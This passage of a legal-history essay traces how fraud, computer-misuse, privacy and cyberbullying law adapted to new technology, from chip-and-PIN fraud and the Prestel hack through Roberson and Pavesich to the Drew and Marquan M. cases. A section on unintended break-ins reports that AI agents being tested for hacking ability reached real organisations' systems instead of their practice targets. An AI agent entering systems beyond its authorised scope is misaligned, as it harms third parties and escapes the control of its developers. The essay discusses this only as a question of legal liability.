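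The difficulty grew when machines began to supply services and credit, which nobody can carry away. English prosecutors had to rely on deception offences, which required proof that somebody had been deceived. If a customer typed a stolen card number into an automatic system, there might be no person who saw it and was deceived.

Parliament dealt with the problem in section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006*. A person can now make a false representation by submitting it "in any form to any system or device" designed to receive or respond to communications, whether or not a human is involved. The Home Office's notes on the Act give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, but considered a special rule unnecessary. The government added one because it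 thought it artificial to treat a lie told to software differently from a false letter that no one reads.

A second change in the Act was probably more important. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the lie deceived anyone or that any money changed hands. They must prove that the defendant dishonestly made a statement, knowing that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. The Home Office notes that someone who misuses a credit card in a shop is guilty even if the merchant is not fooled. A separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly does not require deception. It covers someone who uses false card details to get into a paid website or climbs a wall to watch a football match.

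The victim of this crime is the bank or the cardholder, who loses the money. "Gain" and "loss" in the Act mean gain and loss of money or other property, and the chip-and-PIN machine owns none, so it is not a victim. Parliament had taken a similar approach in the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which treated making a machine respond to a false document as if it were persuading a person, and treated the machine's response as something done to a person's prejudice.

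Legislators could therefore bring dealings with machines under the law of fraud without deciding what a machine understands or giving it any protection. The same method would work for an AI agent that negotiates and pays on its owner's behalf. Someone who lied to the agent to get the owner's money could be guilty of defrauding the owner. But nobody thought that a card reader had interests, so this episode is weak evidence of what a legislature would do if many people believed that a machine could be harmed.

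### Computer time, borrowed passwords and vanishing debts

Using someone else's computer without permission was harder to fit into the old offences. Charles Lund, a graduate student at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, ran jobs on the university's computer without authority. Prosecutors charged him with stealing keys, cards, print-outs and computer time, and the university valued the cards and print-outs at as much as $26,384.16. The trial judge convicted him of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

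In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned a conviction for stealing computer time and print-outs from a university. Larceny meant taking and carrying away a thing, and computer time can't be carried away. The crime of false pretences didn't cover services either. The print-outs were things, but they were worth no more to the university than scrap paper. According to Virginia CLE's *Virginia Business Torts* (2019), the legislature declared computer time and services to be property in 1978. It passed a full Computer Crimes Act in 1984. The Virginia Code's *Property capable of embezzlement* (2014) still lists computer services among the things a person can steal.

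British prosecutors tried a different old offence, forgery. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. They changed stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts. According to Young's *The law that time forgot*, the case concerned a break-in to the Duke of Edinburgh's email box. The two men mainly wanted to show off their skill, and it had not occurred to them that they might be committing forgery.

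Prosecutors nevertheless charged the two men with forgery. Under the 1981 Act, the prosecution had to identify a false "instrument", which could include a disc, tape or other device that stored information electronically. It had trouble doing so, and did not specify one until the judge asked at the end of its case. It chose the part of the Prestel computer that held the number and password while the computer checked them against its records. A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions.

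In the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon explained that the charge failed because Prestel held the password only for a moment before erasing it. To record or store information, in the ordinary meaning of the words, is to keep it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later. The Court of Appeal had also noticed that the Act required the false instrument to induce a person or machine to respond, but here the alleged instrument and the machine were the same piece of equipment. The 1981 rule about machines could not solve that problem. Both courts said they did not regret the outcome. The Court of Appeal held that entering a data bank by a trick was not a crime and that only the legislature could make it one.

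Parliament took twenty-six months to legislate after the Lords' decision. Five days after the ruling, a Home Office minister said the government would wait for the Law Commission (Hansard, 1988). The Commission recommended new offences in 1989, after various groups had asked for legislation. Michael Colvin, a backbench MP, then introduced a bill with government support, and it became the Computer Misuse Act in June 1990. Colvin described its three offences as unauthorised access, unauthorised access with a further aim such as fraud, and unauthorised modification, which he compared to criminal damage (Hansard, 1990).

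Harry Cohen, another MP, objected that the bill did not define "computer" and feared that it could apply to household appliances with some computing functions (Hansard, 1990). The omission made the Act broad, but it also allowed the Act to cover phones and cloud servers, which a 1990 definition might have excluded. Victoria's fertility scheme, which referred to the body of a woman, shows the opposite risk of wording a law too narrowly. A better criticism concerns the evidence, since Colvin believed that misuse was common but admitted that he could not give "any substantiated figure" (Hansard, 1990).

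The Act is still in force, with amendments. In 2006 Parliament extended it to deal more clearly with attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, because it was doubtful whether the modification offence covered them.

The third gap involved money rather than access. John Preddy and others obtained mortgages by making false statements to lenders, who paid by electronic transfer. Prosecutors charged the borrowers under the Theft Act 1968 with obtaining "property belonging to another" by deception. The House of Lords allowed their appeals in July 1996, as The Independent's *Regina v Preddy; R v Slade; R v Dhillon* reported.

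The reason is that a bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer, not a set of banknotes the customer owns. When a lender makes a transfer, its bank owes it less, and the recipient's bank owes the recipient a new debt. The recipient gets something valuable, but it never belonged to the lender. The Law Gazette noted that the same reasoning applied to cheques. Electronic banking had therefore made the flaw more important but had not created it.

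The ruling alarmed lenders and prosecutors. The Law Commission proposed a new offence in October, and in December, about five months after the ruling, Parliament made it a crime to obtain a money transfer by deception. The new offence did not cover earlier conduct. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, reports in *Garner, William* that it found the facts of a 1990 fraud conviction materially similar to Preddy's. In 2006 Parliament replaced the money-transfer offence with the general offence of fraud.

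Parliament took two years to legislate on hacking but only five months on mortgage fraud. Mortgage fraud was quicker because lenders were a small, organised group with a great deal to lose, and everyone already agreed that it was wrong. Parliament only had to restore what people thought the law had been. It was less obvious that looking around someone else's computer should be a crime, so the Law Commission had to work out what was wrong with it. Virginia avoided much of that question for a time by treating computer services as something a person could steal.

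### How far should a hacking statute reach?

Congress passed its first computer crime statute in 1984. A House committee had cited the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, as a realistic picture of what home computers could do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 at first covered mainly computers used by the federal government and banks, but later amendments extended it to almost every computer on the internet.

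One of the main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is intentionally accessing a computer, either without authorisation or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and so obtaining information. The second phrase caused most of the difficulty. When an employee with a password for a database looked something up for a forbidden reason, some courts treated this as a crime and others as a matter for the employer. In *United States v. Drew*, prosecutors even argued that breaking a social network's terms of service was an offence.

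The Supreme Court resolved part of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to search a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. The man who offered the money was working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login but was not allowed to use the database for private purposes.

The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system closed to them, such as particular files or databases. Their motives for using the parts open to them do not matter. She relied mainly on the wording of the statutory definition, but also pointed to the consequences of a broader reading. Employers often reserve office computers for business, so under that reading an employee who read the news at work could become a criminal.

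Justice Thomas, in dissent, relied on an analogy with property. A valet may have the keys to a car and permission to park it, but has no right to take it for a joyride. People usually think about permission this way, but the analogy works less well for computers. Website owners can write long lists of conditions that hardly any visitor reads, and a felony statute would make breaking any of them a possible crime.

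The majority did not decide whether a closed area needs a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a written prohibition is enough. The question affects companies that collect data from websites with automated programs. In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit thought that collecting information from pages open to the public probably did not breach the Act. The Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act reform* explains that the British statute instead limits liability by requiring that the accused knew the access was unauthorised, which protects people who enter the wrong part of a system by mistake.

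### Fraud with the help of AI

AI systems can write convincing messages in any language, imitate a relative's voice and produce fake video of a manager. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 complaints, roughly 2 per cent, mentioned AI, with reported losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 per cent of the total. The real share could be much higher, because the count misses victims who didn't notice that a message or voice was artificial. But some victims may have blamed AI wrongly.

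Existing fraud offences cover most of this conduct. The criminals who faked the Arup call used a familiar kind of deception, though their tools were new. The Fraud Act does not limit the form of a false representation, and the Home Office gave phishing emails as an example in 2006. American prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute. The main obstacles are practical, because offenders are often abroad and can approach many more victims at little cost.

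The law is less clear about people who supply the tools. The Fraud Act criminalises making or supplying articles for use in fraud, including computer programs and data. The supplier must know that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend someone to use it that way. Someone who sells a voice-cloning program built for fraud is probably guilty, but a company that offers a general-purpose model does not commit the offence merely by knowing that some customers will misuse it.

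### Break-ins that no person intended

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The companies had assigned the agents practice targets, but the agents reached real ones. A person who did this deliberately would commit an offence in both Britain and the United States. When an agent does it, it is much harder to say who, if anyone, commits an offence.

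The easy case is a person who tells an AI agent to break into a particular company's computers, because the agent is then a tool, like the telephone line that Gold and Schifreen used. A person may also intend the break-in but not the damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers, far more than he had expected. A federal appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter the computers without permission, and the statute did not require prosecutors to prove that he meant to harm them.

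A developer running a test may lack even that intention. Under the Computer Misuse Act, the accused need not have had a particular computer in mind, so telling an agent to attack whatever it finds might satisfy part of the offence. But the accused must also know that the access is unauthorised, and staff who believe the agent can reach only the company's own practice machines do not know that. Carelessness about the barriers around the test is not enough, and suspecting that they might fail may not be enough either. The American offence also requires intentional access.

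Prosecutors face the same difficulty if they charge the company. English courts generally attribute to a company the intentions of its senior managers, and American federal courts attribute those of employees acting in the course of their work. Both rules require a human being with a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors also cannot charge the AI agent, which is not a legal person and has no property to pay a fine with. Some legislators have proposed bills to stop defendants from blaming an AI system, but prosecutors would still have to prove that a human being had the required intention.

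A legislature could instead punish a company for failing to prevent the break-in. Britain has had an offence of this kind for fraud since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Someone must still have committed the fraud, so adding AI agents to the list would not be enough. Parliament would have to define the forbidden result, such as entry into another organisation's system, without reference to anyone's state of mind. The main objection is that a criminal conviction implies blame, and a careful developer might be prosecuted for behaviour that no one could have predicted. A defence of reasonable precautions would meet much of that objection, but courts would have to decide what precautions are reasonable for systems that their developers do not fully understand.

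Victims can sue without waiting for such a statute. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, not an intention to do harm, and judges can extend it by analogy, as they did in the ginger beer case. A developer that let a hacking agent reach the open internet might therefore have to pay for the damage even if it had committed no crime. Victims who had lost only money would have more difficulty, because courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for that kind of loss.

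## Privacy: the portable camera and two routes to the same right

Nineteenth-century courts were as reluctant to compensate hurt feelings as courts now are to compensate purely financial loss. Judges might increase the damages for an assault or a libel to account for distress, but nobody could sue over an otherwise lawful act that had caused only distress. This gap mattered more once strangers could take a person's picture and print it.

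### Snapshots, gossip and the search for a principle

Until about 1880, a portrait usually required the subject to sit still in front of a large camera. Factory-made dry plates then cut exposures to a fraction of a second, and manufacturers began selling cameras small enough to hold in the hand. George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 was expensive at $25, but it took no skill to use. After finishing a roll of a hundred pictures, the owner mailed the camera back to the factory for developing. Meanwhile, the circulation of American daily newspapers more than tripled between 1870 and 1890, and many of them printed gossip about private people.

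In June 1890 the actress Marion Manola asked a New York court to stop the use of a photograph that a man had taken of her by flashlight from a theatre box while she was on stage in costume. Nobody appeared for the defence, and she won. That December the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued in *The Right to Privacy* that the common law already gave people like her a right to be let alone. They blamed "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" for invading domestic life.

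They could not rely on libel, because it protects reputation and generally allows people to publish the truth. They started from the rule that nobody may publish another person's private manuscript without consent. Both sides had accepted that rule in *Millar v Taylor*, the copyright case of 1769. The article opens with a remark by one of the judges in that case about making common law without a precedent.

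Courts usually described the rule as a protection of property. Warren and Brandeis replied that it also covered writings with no market value. Suppose a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Anyone who gets hold of the diary may not publish the entry or reveal what it records. Copyright would protect only the wording, so the law must be protecting the man's control over the fact. Warren and Brandeis found support in *Prince Albert v Strange* (1849). Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own amusement, and a workman secretly kept some copies, which reached a publisher. The court forbade the publisher to exhibit the etchings or even to print a catalogue describing them.

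Other rulings relied on contract or on a duty of confidence. In 1888 an English court stopped a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait because the sales broke an implied term of their contract. The judge asked what would happen if someone had taken the picture secretly, and the customer's lawyer admitted that there would then be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis used this exchange to show that contract law, which had been adequate while a portrait required a sitting, gave no protection against a stranger with one of the new hand-held cameras.

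Warren and Brandeis concluded that these decisions rested on a principle of "inviolate personality", which judges could apply to a person's face, conversation and home life. Newspapers could still report matters of public interest, so they could mention a congressional candidate's speech impediment but not a private person's. The right would rarely cover spoken gossip, and it ended if the person consented to publication. Victims could sue for damages and sometimes obtain an injunction. Criminal penalties would need legislation, which legislatures eventually passed for sharing intimate images without consent.

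The argument's weakness was that the judges in the older cases had said they were protecting property, contract or trust. Warren and Brandeis described those cases more broadly than the judges had. A court may do this, as the readings of the ginger beer case show, but it does not have to.

### "Flour of the Family"

Abigail Roberson, a teenager in Rochester, New York, discovered that a milling company had put her portrait on about 25,000 posters under the words "Flour of the Family". Shops, warehouses and saloons displayed the posters. She said that people who recognised her had jeered at her and she had taken to her bed from the shock. She sued the company and its printer for $15,000 and asked for an injunction. She did not claim libel, since the picture was a good likeness and the advertisement did not ridicule her.

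The lower courts ruled that she had a case, but in June 1902 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed it by four votes to three. Chief Judge Parker (1902), in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co. et al*, found no precedent for a right of privacy and no mention of one in the great legal treatises. He also saw no way for a court to limit such a right. If the poster violated a right to be let alone, he reasoned, so would an unflattering description or an insult from a neighbour, and the courts would face "a vast amount of litigation". A legislature could forbid the use of people's pictures in advertisements without creating a broader right.

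Judge Gray, in dissent, thought the law would certainly protect Roberson's unpublished writings and that her face deserved at least as much protection. He accepted that people could no longer prevent strangers from photographing them, but saw no reason to let a business profit from the photographs.

The decision was widely unpopular. *The Roberson Privacy Controversy* (Kornstein, 2006) describes the attacks in the *New York Times* and elsewhere, which led a majority judge to take the unusual step of defending the ruling in a law journal. Kornstein also finds sexism throughout the case, including in Parker's remark that other women would have taken the poster as a compliment to their beauty.

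At its next session, in 1903, the legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and allowed the victim to sue for damages and an injunction. The statute was very close to the rule Parker had suggested. It did not restrict gossip columns, which had been Warren and Brandeis's main complaint, so the newspapers that had taken Roberson's side lost little by supporting it.

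When Parker ran for President in 1904, he complained that photographers were following him and his family. Roberson wrote to remind him that he had no right to privacy, and cited his own opinion as her authority. The *New York Times* printed her letter on its front page.

### "The man who did"

In November 1903 the *Atlanta Constitution* carried a life insurance advertisement that showed a healthy man, captioned "The man who did", next to a sickly one who had not bought insurance. A statement under the healthy man's picture said that he had a policy and was drawing dividends. The healthy man was Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, who had no policy with the company and had not agreed to appear. The company's agent had got the negative from a photographer. Pavesich sued for $25,000, claiming libel and a breach of his right of privacy, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

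In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co. et al* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously reversed that decision on both claims. Justice Andrew Cobb agreed with Parker that no court before 1890 had based a ruling on a right of privacy. But he distinguished between a claim new in principle, which judges must leave to the legislature, and one new only in its facts. He thought Pavesich's claim relied on an old principle, because the law had long protected personal liberty. He reasoned that people who are free to appear in public when they like must also be free to stay out of sight. He also found signs of the right in the rules against eavesdropping, disturbing noise and unreasonable searches.

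He also appealed to natural law, the idea that people have some rights whether or not any government has granted them. In his view, anyone with a normal mind knew by instinct that some matters were private. He compared a man whose face an advertiser was using to a slave with "a merciless master".

Allen (2012), in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, thinks Cobb's arguments from existing law were enough to support the right. But she defends his appeal to natural law and his comparison with slavery because they present privacy as part of freedom. The comparison still wildly exaggerated what happened to Pavesich, in a state where slavery had ended only forty years earlier.

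Cobb had a stronger reply to Parker's fear of endless litigation. Judges and juries already had to draw difficult lines in other kinds of case, and he saw no reason why privacy should be harder. Public officials and candidates gave up some of their privacy. The freedom to express opinions limited the right further, but it did not protect an advertiser who printed a stranger's face, because the advertiser was not expressing an opinion.

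The two courts read much the same precedents but disagreed about what the lack of an earlier ruling meant. Parker wanted a clear principle that already governed the case, while Cobb needed only a right that fitted the existing rules and that no authority had ruled out.

### How the two rights grew

New York passed its statute within about a year of the *Roberson* ruling, and Georgia's highest court decided Pavesich's case sixteen months after the advertisement appeared. The difference in speed is small, but the New York statute applied to future conduct and so came too late for Roberson, while Pavesich could benefit from the ruling in his own case.

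The bigger difference was in scope. Over the next half-century, courts in most American states recognised a right of privacy, and many cited *Pavesich*. In 1960 William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley, reviewed more than 300 cases and concluded that judges had created four torts, or civil wrongs: intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs, publicising embarrassing private facts, placing someone in a false light before the public, and appropriating a person's name or likeness for one's own advantage. He thought they had little in common beyond the phrase "to be let alone". The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, adopted his scheme in 1977.

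Prosser's scheme set out what a claimant had to prove, partly answering Parker's objection that the right had no boundaries. But critics believed he had lost the idea behind the right. Edward Bloustein argued in 1964 that all four wrongs injure the same thing, human dignity. Allen similarly complains that the modern labels hide Cobb's point about freedom. She notes that lawyers today would classify Pavesich's case as appropriation and false light.

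New York's statute covers little more than appropriation. In 1988 a newspaper photographer trespassed on the grounds of a psychiatric hospital and photographed a patient, Pamela Howell, walking with a woman who was then in the news. Howell had kept her stay secret from almost everyone. The Court of Appeals rejected her claim in 1993 because the picture illustrated a newsworthy story and was therefore not an advertisement or a use for trade. According to Kornstein, the court still relied on *Roberson* in 2000 to deny that the state had any common-law right of privacy.

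New York's right expanded somewhat over time. In the 1960s its judges allowed the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn to use the statute against a largely invented biography. The legislature extended the statute to cover the use of a person's voice in 1995, and in 2020 it gave the heirs of performers and some other well-known people control over certain commercial uses. But every extension had to fit the words of the statute or win a vote in the legislature.

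Courts also developed a kind of property right from the protection of people's feelings. In 1953 two chewing-gum companies were fighting over the right to print baseball players' photographs on cards. One had exclusive contracts with players, but the right to privacy protected a player's own feelings, so he could not sell it. A federal appeal court, trying to apply New York law, recognised a separate "right of publicity" that a player could transfer to a company. New York's highest court later held that the state had no such right outside the statute, but many other states adopted it. The right now mostly serves celebrities who want to be paid for the use of their image.

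Georgia's right to privacy later expanded in a way Cobb probably had not imagined. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court relied on the *Pavesich* line of cases when it struck down a law against consensual sodomy between adults. Supporters saw this as a natural application of the liberty Cobb had described. Critics accused the judges of imposing their own social views, which is the usual objection to deriving broad rights from general principles.

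Judges could also narrow the right they had created. After a Georgia television station named a young woman who had been raped and killed, her father sued for invasion of privacy. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the constitutional guarantee of a free press protected the broadcast because the reporter had taken her name from public court records. The tort of publicising private facts, the closest to what Warren and Brandeis wanted, has been difficult to use against the press since.

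A right of privacy created by a legislature can be as broad as one created by judges. Rhode Island's highest court refused to recognise a right of privacy in 1909, but in 1980 the state's legislature enacted one that covered all four of Prosser's torts. New York's right is narrow largely because of the wording its legislature chose in 1903 and because its judges refused to add to it.

Judges may also leave a principle unused, as they did in England. Warren and Brandeis had built their argument mostly on English cases, yet the *Media Law Handbook* notes that English courts did not recognise privacy as a common-law right. They changed course only after Parliament required them, in the Human Rights Act 1998, to take account of the right to respect for private life. In 2004 the House of Lords extended the old duty of confidence to find for the model Naomi Campbell, whom a newspaper had photographed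 leaving a meeting of Narcotics Anonymous.

The comparison between New York and Georgia also has limits. The Georgia judges had read both opinions in *Roberson*, knew how badly the public had received it, and quoted Gray's dissent at length. Pavesich also had a simpler case, because the advertisement contained a lie about him. Still, the comparison shows that a court's refusal can lead quickly to a statute when the public is angry and the remedy places little burden on powerful groups, and that a right stated as a principle can later cover situations nobody had in mind.

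The privacy cases offer much less guidance about a claimant whose standing is in doubt. Parker and Cobb disagreed about what the law owed Roberson and Pavesich, but neither judge had to ask whether either plaintiff could hold rights at all. Cobb's argument depended on the claimant being human, since he derived the right from human instinct and from liberties that every person already had. A judge could not apply that reasoning to an AI system without first deciding whether the system can hold rights, which is the question in dispute.

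### Listening without entering

Privacy torts mostly protect people from other private parties. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government by forbidding unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Before the telephone, officers usually had to enter a house or seize a letter to learn what people were saying in private.

Federal agents investigating Roy Olmstead, a former police officer who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, tapped telephone lines for months without a warrant. They attached their wires in the streets and in the basement of an office building, without entering the suspects' homes or offices. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–4. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not searched a place or seized an object, because they had only listened. He added that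 Congress could protect telephone calls by statute.

Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented. He argued that the Amendment was meant to protect people's private lives, and that judges had to apply it to methods its framers could not have foreseen. He predicted that the government would one day be able to copy papers without taking them out of a drawer. A timeline entry on *Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article, "The Right to Privacy"* notes that the dissent expanded his view of privacy, which in 1890 had focused on photographs and gossip.

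Congress took up part of Taft's invitation in the Communications Act of 1934, though probably without meaning to. One section, largely copied from an earlier radio law, provided that no person could intercept a communication and divulge it without the sender's permission. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that "no person" included federal agents, so prosecutors could not use what agents had heard as evidence in federal trials. The Justice Department decided that agents could still listen as long as nobody repeated the conversation outside the government, and the wiretapping continued.

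The Act also did nothing about hidden microphones, and the courts kept judging their use by whether there had been a physical entry. In 1942 the Supreme Court allowed agents to hold a listening device against the outside of an office wall. In 1961 it ruled against police who had pushed a microphone through a wall until it touched a heating duct. The people inside lost the same amount of privacy in both cases, but the results differed because only the second device had entered the premises, by a few inches.

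The Court abandoned this test in *Katz v. United States* in 1967. FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on gambling information. The Court ruled for Katz by seven to one, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". He had shut the booth door and was entitled to assume that nobody else was listening. The agents had good grounds for suspicion but needed a warrant. Justice Black objected that eavesdropping was well known when the Amendment was written, and that the framers could have mentioned it if they had wanted to forbid it.

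Later courts took their test from a separate opinion by Justice Harlan. Under this test, the Constitution protects a person's privacy if the person actually expected it and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The test can adapt to new devices, but it is partly circular. If people get used to surveillance, they expect less privacy, and the Constitution may then protect less of it.

*Katz* required a warrant, and an earlier ruling that year had described some of the safeguards a wiretapping law would need. Congress set out a full procedure in 1968. Investigators had to persuade a judge that they had good reason to suspect one of a list of serious crimes and that ordinary methods would not work. An order could last up to thirty days, and agents had to avoid recording irrelevant conversations as far as possible. The statute also made it a crime for private people to tap telephones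 and allowed victims to sue. It protected only communications that someone could hear, so Congress extended it to email and other data in 1986.

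## Cyberbullying: a named wrong that proved hard to define in law

Privacy law mostly protects secrets and private conversations. It offers little to someone who receives cruel messages, or whose classmates post insults that reveal nothing private. By the 2000s, people were calling this behaviour cyberbullying. Legislators in many places passed laws against it, but judges struck down several because they also covered legally protected speech.

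### From the playground to the law

Children have always bullied one another, but researchers began to study the effects seriously only in the 1970s. Dan Olweus, a psychologist who worked in Sweden and Norway, defined bullying as repeated, intentional harm by someone with more power than the victim. American law mostly left the problem to teachers unless the bully committed some other wrong, such as assault.

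Georgia passed the first state law on school bullying in 1999. It covered attempts and threats to injure someone and displays of force that made a pupil fear immediate harm, so it did not apply to insults or rumours. A pupil who broke the rule three times in a year had to move to an alternative school. Other states followed, many of them after the April 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, which many people blamed on bullying, though that explanation is doubtful. Montana was the last state to pass a law, in 2015.

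The word "cyberbullying" was in print by the late 1990s, and Bill Belsey, a Canadian teacher, then did much to popularise it. Olweus's three features of bullying (intent to harm, repetition and an imbalance of power) are harder to apply online. A bully may post something only once, but thousands of people can read it and pass it on. It is also hard to say who has more power when the bully is anonymous. A law that requires all three features will miss many serious cases, but dropping them may extend it to ordinary rudeness.

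### The death of Megan Meier

Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old in O'Fallon, Missouri, had been a classmate of Lori Drew's daughter. According to the federal indictment, Drew and others created a MySpace profile in September 2006 for a fictitious sixteen-year-old boy called Josh Evans, using a photograph of a real boy without his knowledge. "Josh" flirted with Megan for some days and then told her he was moving away. On 16 October he broke off the friendship and told her the world would be better off if she were gone. Megan killed herself, and Drew had the account deleted.

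Prosecutors did not prove every part of this account at trial. A teenager who worked for Drew testified that she had written the last message herself. Drew's motive is also unclear, although TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, suggests she wanted to find out about rumours concerning her daughter.

The case attracted national attention about a year later, and many people demanded that Drew be punished, but local prosecutors concluded that she had committed no crime. Missouri's harassment statute referred to messages in writing or by telephone and required that the sender's purpose be to frighten or disturb, which would have been hard to prove. One Missouri town soon made online harassment an offence, according to the Digital Media Law Project, but a new law could not apply to what Drew had already done.

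Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles then took up the case. Drew and Megan both lived in Missouri, but the prosecutors claimed jurisdiction because MySpace was based in California. According to press reports cited by the Digital Media Law Project, they first considered charging Drew with defrauding the website. In May 2008 they charged her mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. MySpace's terms of service required members to give truthful information and forbade them to harass others. Prosecutors argued that anyone who deliberately broke those terms was using MySpace's computers without authorisation.

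The charge was a felony only if Drew had used the website to commit another crime or a civil wrong. Prosecutors relied on the civil wrong of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, which requires extreme conduct and either intention or recklessness. The jury did not find it proved that she had used the site to inflict such distress on Megan, and acquitted her of the felony. It could not agree on a conspiracy charge. It convicted her only of the lesser offence of accessing the computers without authorisation, on the basis that she had broken the website's rules.

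Judge George Wu set the verdict aside in *United States v. Drew* (2009). He accepted that terms of service can define who is allowed to use a website, but held that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if breaking them alone were a crime. He quoted Holmes's remark on fair warning from the case of the stolen aeroplane. Ordinary people expect that breaking a contract may get them sued, not prosecuted. The statute did not specify which terms mattered, and a website's owner could decide what was criminal by changing the terms at any time.

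Wu's main concern was that police and prosecutors would have no guidance about whom to charge. MySpace had more than 400 million profiles. Under the government's theory, a lonely person who lied about his height would be a criminal, and so would a parent who used the site to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. Megan herself had broken the site's rules, which required members to be at least fourteen. Wu also noted that nothing in the statute's history suggested Congress had considered applying it to cyberbullying. The government dropped its appeal.

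### New statutes and a failed federal bill

In 2008 Missouri's legislature amended the state's harassment statute so that it no longer covered only messages sent in writing or by telephone. The amendment also made it an offence to communicate with someone aged seventeen or under and, without good cause, recklessly cause them emotional distress. Anyone aged twenty-one or over who harassed a minor could be guilty of a felony. The new wording could well have covered Drew.

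Another part of the amended statute criminalized repeated unwanted communication to a person. Missouri's Supreme Court struck that part down in 2012 because it would have applied to protesters who kept picketing a business after its owner asked them to stop. The court upheld a clause that looked broader, on acts that frighten or distress people, but only by reading it narrowly.

US Representative Linda Sánchez of California introduced the Megan Meier Cyberbullying Prevention Act in 2008 and again in 2009. It would have allowed up to two years in prison for sending electronic messages with intent to "coerce, intimidate, harass, or cause substantial emotional distress", if the messages supported "severe, repeated, and hostile behavior". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, pointed out that a blogger who repeatedly and angrily urged a politician to change his vote might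 be guilty. Members of both parties expressed doubts at a hearing in September 2009, and the bill never reached a vote.

The states went further. In the early 2020s the Cyberbullying Research Center counted about 48 states whose bullying laws mentioned cyberbullying or online harassment. About 45 provided for punishment by schools and 44 for criminal penalties, and 17 extended their school laws to off-campus conduct. Insurance Journal (2016) had reported that at least 18 states had criminal penalties for cyberbullying. The figures of 44 and 18 probably count different things, since the 44 includes states with general offences of electronic harassment.

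School discipline is easier to justify than a criminal record, but schools are also subject to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled for a Pennsylvania student whose school suspended her from its cheerleading squad for a vulgar message she posted over a weekend. The Court added that schools may still have reason to act against serious bullying or harassment off campus.

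### Albany County's law and its replacement

In 2010 New York's legislature passed the Dignity for All Students Act, which forbade bullying on school property and relied on training, reporting and school discipline. As first passed, the act did not appear to cover cyberbullying. Later that year Albany County made cyberbullying a crime punishable by up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. The state did not add electronic bullying to its school law until 2012.

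The county defined cyberbullying as "any act of communicating" by mechanical or electronic means in which the sender had no legitimate purpose and intended to "harass, annoy, threaten, abuse, taunt, intimidate, torment, humiliate" or otherwise inflict significant emotional harm. Its examples included embarrassing photographs, hate mail and private, false or sexual information. The law protected "any minor or person". Police also used it to arrest four teenagers who had posted a rap, according to *State's top court questions efficacy of cyberbullying law*, in The Altamont Enterprise.

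A month after the law took effect, a sixteen-year-old known in court as Marquan M. created an anonymous Facebook page. He posted photographs of classmates and other teenagers with vulgar descriptions of their supposed sexual habits and partners. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the law.

New York's highest court threw out the conviction by five votes to two (Walsh, 2014, *N.Y. High Court Rejects Local Law Against Cyberbullying*). In *People v Marquan M* (2014), Judge Graffeo did not suggest that the defendant had a right to publish the posts. But under the American doctrine of overbreadth, a court can strike down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the defendant could have been punished under a narrower law. Albany's law covered telephone calls meant to annoy an adult and emails that revealed private information about a company.

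The county admitted that the law was too broad. It asked the court to keep a small part of it, covering sexually explicit photographs, private sexual information and false sexual information sent to hurt a child. Graffeo replied that judges could delete the words "or person" but could not rewrite the rest. If they did, someone reading the law would not know what it prohibited.

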